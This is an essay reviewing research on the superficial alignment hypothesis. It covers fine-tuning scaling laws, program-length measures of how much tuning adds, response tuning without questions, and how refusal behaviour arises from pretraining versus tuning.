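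Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that fine-tuning on a few examples should bring a model close to its best score on any task. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on one task at a time, with up to 10,000 examples. The tasks were grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), questions that need two facts in sequence, coding, and instruction following. For instruction following, they trained on either Conifer, whose prompts contain many constraints, or Dolly, whose prompts contain none, and tested on IFEval.

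The scores kept rising with more examples, following a power law, P = a·D^(1/b), where P is the score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on word problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500.

The table shows how much ten times as much data raises each score in relative terms, calculated from their fitted values of b.

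| Task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Two-step questions | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| IFEval, trained on Conifer | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| IFEval, trained on Dolly | 12% | 16% | 17% |

These figures partly support both views. Scores keep rising with more data, but each further gain needs far more of it, and training on the first 100 word problems produces more than half the score that training on 7,500 does. All three models also improved faster on IFEval when their training data contained constraints, so practice seems to help models obey them.

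To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the wrong answers of Llama 3 models as errors of format, reasoning or, in mathematics, calculation. Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then stayed roughly level, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also report that the total number of mistakes correlates very closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in mathematics for Llama-3-8B). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a wrong answer in the right format with correct arithmetic almost has to contain a reasoning error, so the two counts rise and fall together. Format errors also correlated closely with the total in mathematics (r² of 0.93).

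The most useful experiment compares two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on about 1,000 of LIMA's general examples and the other on about 1,000 examples of the task itself. On GSM8K, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the task version 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, and preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the task version 0.24% of the time. A judge's strong preference for conversational answers can therefore hide a threefold difference in accuracy. On two-step questions the judge did prefer the more accurate model, so the problem doesn't affect every task.

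### Did the fine-tuned models learn to reason?

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't learn all its capabilities in pretraining. But they tested every model without demonstrations, so their results don't show how well the base models could already solve the problems with a good prompt.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.7% of GSM8K correctly when given eight solved examples in the prompt. According to Raghavendra and colleagues' formula, Llama-3-8B would need about 3,000 training examples to reach that score. The comparison is rough because the models are different releases and the test settings differ. Still, much of the apparent growth in reasoning may come from the model learning to do reliably, without examples in the prompt, what it could already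 do with them.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn new facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. The first was directly about the event, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The second required another step, such as naming that artist's father. They put the relevant news item into the prompt and compared the base model with a version fine-tuned on older two-step questions. The base model correctly answered 49% of the direct questions and 34% of the two-step ones, while the fine-tuned model correctly answered 86% and 71%.

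The base model got half of the direct questions wrong even though the answers were in its prompt, so missing knowledge can't be the main cause. After fine-tuning on LIMA, it answered 58% and 48% correctly. General practice in answering questions therefore closed some of the gap, and practice on the specific task closed much more. It is hard to say whether the model gained a new capability or learned a new format, and the hypothesis has the same ambiguity.

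Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute a similar criticism to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They think the critics and supporters are talking past each other, and offer a definition under which both sets of findings can be true.

### Measuring a skill by the length of a program

They ask how much information one must add to a model before it performs a task well. If a little is enough, the model already contained most of what the task requires.

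They define a task by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring an output. In grade-school mathematics, one input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the output "five" scores 1. A program's score on the task, written score(P), is its average over all inputs. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is then the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

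C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Without a language model, the shortest program that solves word problems is presumably huge, because it has to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. The conditional complexity, C(T at δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that can also use a model's weights, θ. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model holds about the task. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many tasks with high complexity have low conditional complexity given a pretrained model.

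Including the target score helps answer the critics' objection. A short program might bring a model to 70% while reaching 90% takes a very long one, so a score that keeps rising with more data doesn't refute the hypothesis at the lower target. But including the score also makes it less clear what result would refute the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short the program or how high the score must be, and report the whole trade-off between the two.

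Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly. They therefore built programs in several ways and recorded the best score at each length, which gives an upper limit on the complexity. There were three kinds:

- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt and places it before each question.
- **Small datasets.** The program contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
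- **Adapters.** The program contains a small set of extra weights, already trained, and adds them to the model.

The compression uses the model itself, so the more the model expects a token, the fewer bits that token takes to store. The length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program, even if a researcher spent months searching for the right prompt.

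### What short programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 (3B) and Olmo 3 (7B and 32B). With an empty prompt, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts. If this program was also a prompt, the script took up 3,704 of the 4,358 bits, leaving about 80 bytes for the prompt itself.

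The result for translation was similar. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 22.6 to 34.4.

To reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, the models needed programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. That is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining, but more than 2,000 times as long as the program that brought out most of Olmo 3 32B's ability in word problems. This is consistent with the poor results of prompted Llama 2 models on IFEval.

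They repeated the measurement on the same models at three stages: with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training (their term for all later tuning). The table gives the best score any program reached from each starting point. They don't state every value.

| Starting point | Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | SmolLM3, GSM8K | SmolLM3, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% | not stated | not stated |
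| Pretrained | 67.6% | 68.5% | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| Post-trained | not stated | not stated | 82.8% | 70.5% |

Pretraining therefore makes strong scores reachable, but often only with long programs. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on word problems and about 3 megabytes on IFEval. With 12.5-kilobyte programs, both pretrained models were still far below their best. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference. This suggests that post-training mainly shortens the program a model needs to use what it learned in pretraining.

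Even a model that started from random weights satisfied about a quarter of IFEval's constraints after fine-tuning, which is further evidence that scores in the twenties mean little.

The comparison between the stages has some weaknesses. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 both saw training data for GSM8K and IFEval during post-training, so a short program may have worked partly because the developers had already taught the task. They tested two more tasks to check for this. SmolLM3 was also trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between its first pretraining stage and its post-training. If the researchers took the pretrained model from the end of the first stage, as they did in most of their experiments, some of its 24-point gain on word problems came from that middle stage.

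The longest program in the study is probably much longer than necessary, so the true complexity could be far lower than reported. SmolLM3 reached its best pretrained score on GSM8K only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights. A program that long contains a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. But the fine-tuning data takes up only about 4 megabytes, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

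SmolLM3's post-trained scores are also higher than any the programs reached with its pretrained weights, so shorter programs are only part of the result. This doesn't prove that post-training added ability, since a better program might exist.

### How long is URIAL as a program?

The URIAL prompt has 1,011 tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so identifying each one takes about 15 bits (2¹⁵ is 32,768), and the whole prompt takes about 15,165 bits, or 1.9 kilobytes, before compression. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that 151 kilobytes, about 80 times the size of the URIAL prompt, was enough for strong performance on some of their tasks.

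URIAL's prompt is short, so a base model that fails at a task with it might succeed with a somewhat longer one. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Length isn't the only problem, though. The program that raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on word problems was less than a third as long as URIAL. It could be short because it only had to handle one task, while URIAL has to handle every request. The method that Vergara-Browne and colleagues call URIAL is a task description with two examples, not the chat prompt that Lin and colleagues wrote. Nobody seems to have measured how long a program must be to produce a good general assistant.

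### Training on answers without questions

Another way to find out what tuning adds is to remove part of it. An and colleagues fine-tuned base models on answers without the questions, a method they call response tuning. This shows the model what good answers look like, but not which questions they answer. If it can then answer new questions properly, it must have learned to connect questions with answers in pretraining.

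Response tuning was tested on four base models with three sets of answers, and people judged the results on 805 requests. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, they found 90% of the response-tuned model's answers acceptable on average, and 94% of the untuned model's answers unacceptable. They also compared response-tuned and normally tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and called 72% to 82% of the pairs a tie, depending on the training data. They preferred the normally tuned model in 13% to 21% of the pairs and the response-tuned one in 4% to 7%.

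An and colleagues read the cases where normal tuning won and found that its answers often had a format better suited to the request. So one thing paired examples do teach may be how to match the form of an answer to the request, and IFEval tests an extreme version of that skill.

On GSM8K, with eight solved examples in the prompt, the base Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.7%, the normally tuned version 51.0% and the response-tuned version 43.6%. Both kinds of tuning made the model worse at these word problems, since the training data contained little that would improve that skill.

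Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, ran almost the same experiment at about the same time. They trained Llama-2-7B on only the answers from LIMA's examples and compared it with a version trained on the full question-answer pairs. Under GPT-4-style grading on AlpacaEval, the answers-only model won 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the untuned model won 2.4%. Results were similar for OLMo-7B (43.7% and 4.7%), which matters because its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its pretraining.

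They also tested whether base models can match answers to questions, by taking pairs of questions and measuring how often the model gave a question's own answer a higher probability than the other question's answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Apparently, the base model can match answers to questions but gives both answers too low a probability to write either one.

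But this test is easy, because the answers to two random questions are usually about different subjects. A harder test would pair an answer that obeys a constraint with the same answer edited to break it, or a follow-up that builds on the conversation with one that ignores it. It would show whether the base model already ranks the better response higher, even when prompting fails to produce it.

### Training on poems and chess games

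Hewitt and colleagues then trained each model on a single kind of task, which should have taught it to give the wrong kind of answer to general requests. They compared its answers to such requests with those of the LIMA-tuned version of the same model. The table gives the single-task model's win rate.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
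| Word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems usually answered ordinary questions in prose. When asked how US states got their names, it explained that many names come from geographical features or early settlers. The model trained on word problems also answered ordinary questions normally, but it tended to end with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. Only the model trained on chess failed, because almost every answer it gave was a chess game.

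Finally, they wrote rules by hand and used them to adjust Llama-2-7B's output without any training. At each step, a program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a factor that depends on the rules, then rescales the results to add up to 1. One rule makes the model more likely to stop as the answer gets longer. Another lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The last changes the probability of 15 words by a fixed amount, mostly to stop the model from copying formatting marks or refusing by mistake.

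The adjusted model won 24.4% of its comparisons, about as many as the best model trained on a single task. Removing any one rule lowered its win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rule against repeated tokens works much like the repetition penalty in URIAL's decoding settings.

The results don't show that three rules make a good assistant. The comparison model was weak, tuned on only about 1,000 examples, and it still beat the rule-based model about three times out of four. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers and say that only one is really good.

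Both groups' main experiments test single requests, where a short prompt already does well, and include no follow-up questions or constraints that a program can check. The results are strong evidence that base models learn to answer questions in pretraining, but they leave open whether base models also learn to keep track of a conversation or obey a word limit. Testing this would take little compute: train Llama-2-7B on answers alone, then run IFEval and both turns of MT-Bench.

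### The same reinforcement learning on base and tuned models

If official tuning mainly makes existing skills easier to reach, a base model should be able to match a tuned one after the right further training. A result from Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, is consistent with this, although it isn't a strong test. They trained base and instruct versions of three models with the same reinforcement learning method. The models had to work out what a person wanted from some background and a single question, such as whether to quit a stressful job. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of that person's needs.

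| Model | Base, before | Instruct, before | Base, after | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.416 | 0.383 | 0.457 | 0.450 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.607 | 0.595 |

After training, the two versions of each model were almost level, and the base version was slightly ahead in two of the three pairs. But they were about as close before training, so the base models had little gap to close. The experiment shows only that the instruct models' earlier tuning gave them no lasting advantage on this task. The judge was also the model that supplied the training reward, so it could have favoured answers trained to score well with it. Every test was a single question, so the method's effect on the gaps in conversation and constraints is unknown.

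### Does a gap in skill show where an assistant's values come from?

A tuned assistant has values as well as skills, in the sense that it favours some actions, avoids others and refuses certain requests. Its values could have come from pretraining even if prompting can't reproduce its skills, and they could have come from tuning even if a two-kilobyte prompt reproduces most of its behaviour.

Skill tests measure how well a model does what someone asks, whereas its values concern what it tends to do when it could do many things. If a prompted model forgets a word limit in the second turn, it has followed instructions poorly, but that isn't evidence of whether it would deceive the user. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately describe models as "adapted" to a task, not "aligned", so that readers won't confuse their results with claims about AI safety.

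An and colleagues' work on refusals comes closest to testing values directly. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers and trained models on the answers alone. Each refusal explained the safety policy behind it, but the training data left out the harmful request. These models refused harmful requests much more often than models trained without refusals. With enough examples, they came close to models also trained on the requests, and they were no more likely to refuse harmless ones.

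Nothing in the tuning linked refusals to harmful requests, so the models' ability to recognise such requests must have come from pretraining. But they refused far less when their tuning data contained no refusals, so their tendency to act on that recognition came mostly from tuning. A test of recognition alone would have missed the effect of tuning.

A short prompt that makes a base model refuse shows that the model can refuse. The prompt's shortness doesn't show that pretraining favoured refusal, because an equally short prompt might make the model comply. In that case, pretraining made both behaviours possible and the prompt determined which one appeared. To test which behaviour pretraining favoured, researchers could train some copies of a base model to refuse and others to comply, then compare how many examples each behaviour takes. A large difference would suggest that pretraining favoured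 the behaviour that took fewer examples. None of these studies made that comparison.

Refusals are also only a small part of what people mean by values, and a model can learn to produce them as stock phrases. An and colleagues leave flattery and social bias, which are harder to spot in a single answer, to future research.

Gaps in skill make values harder to study. Suppose a prompted base model gives good advice at first and dangerous advice three messages later. It may have had no stable tendency to avoid harm, or it may have lost track of what the user said. A tuned model that gives safe advice throughout could differ in either respect, so comparing the two models would not show what tuning had changed.
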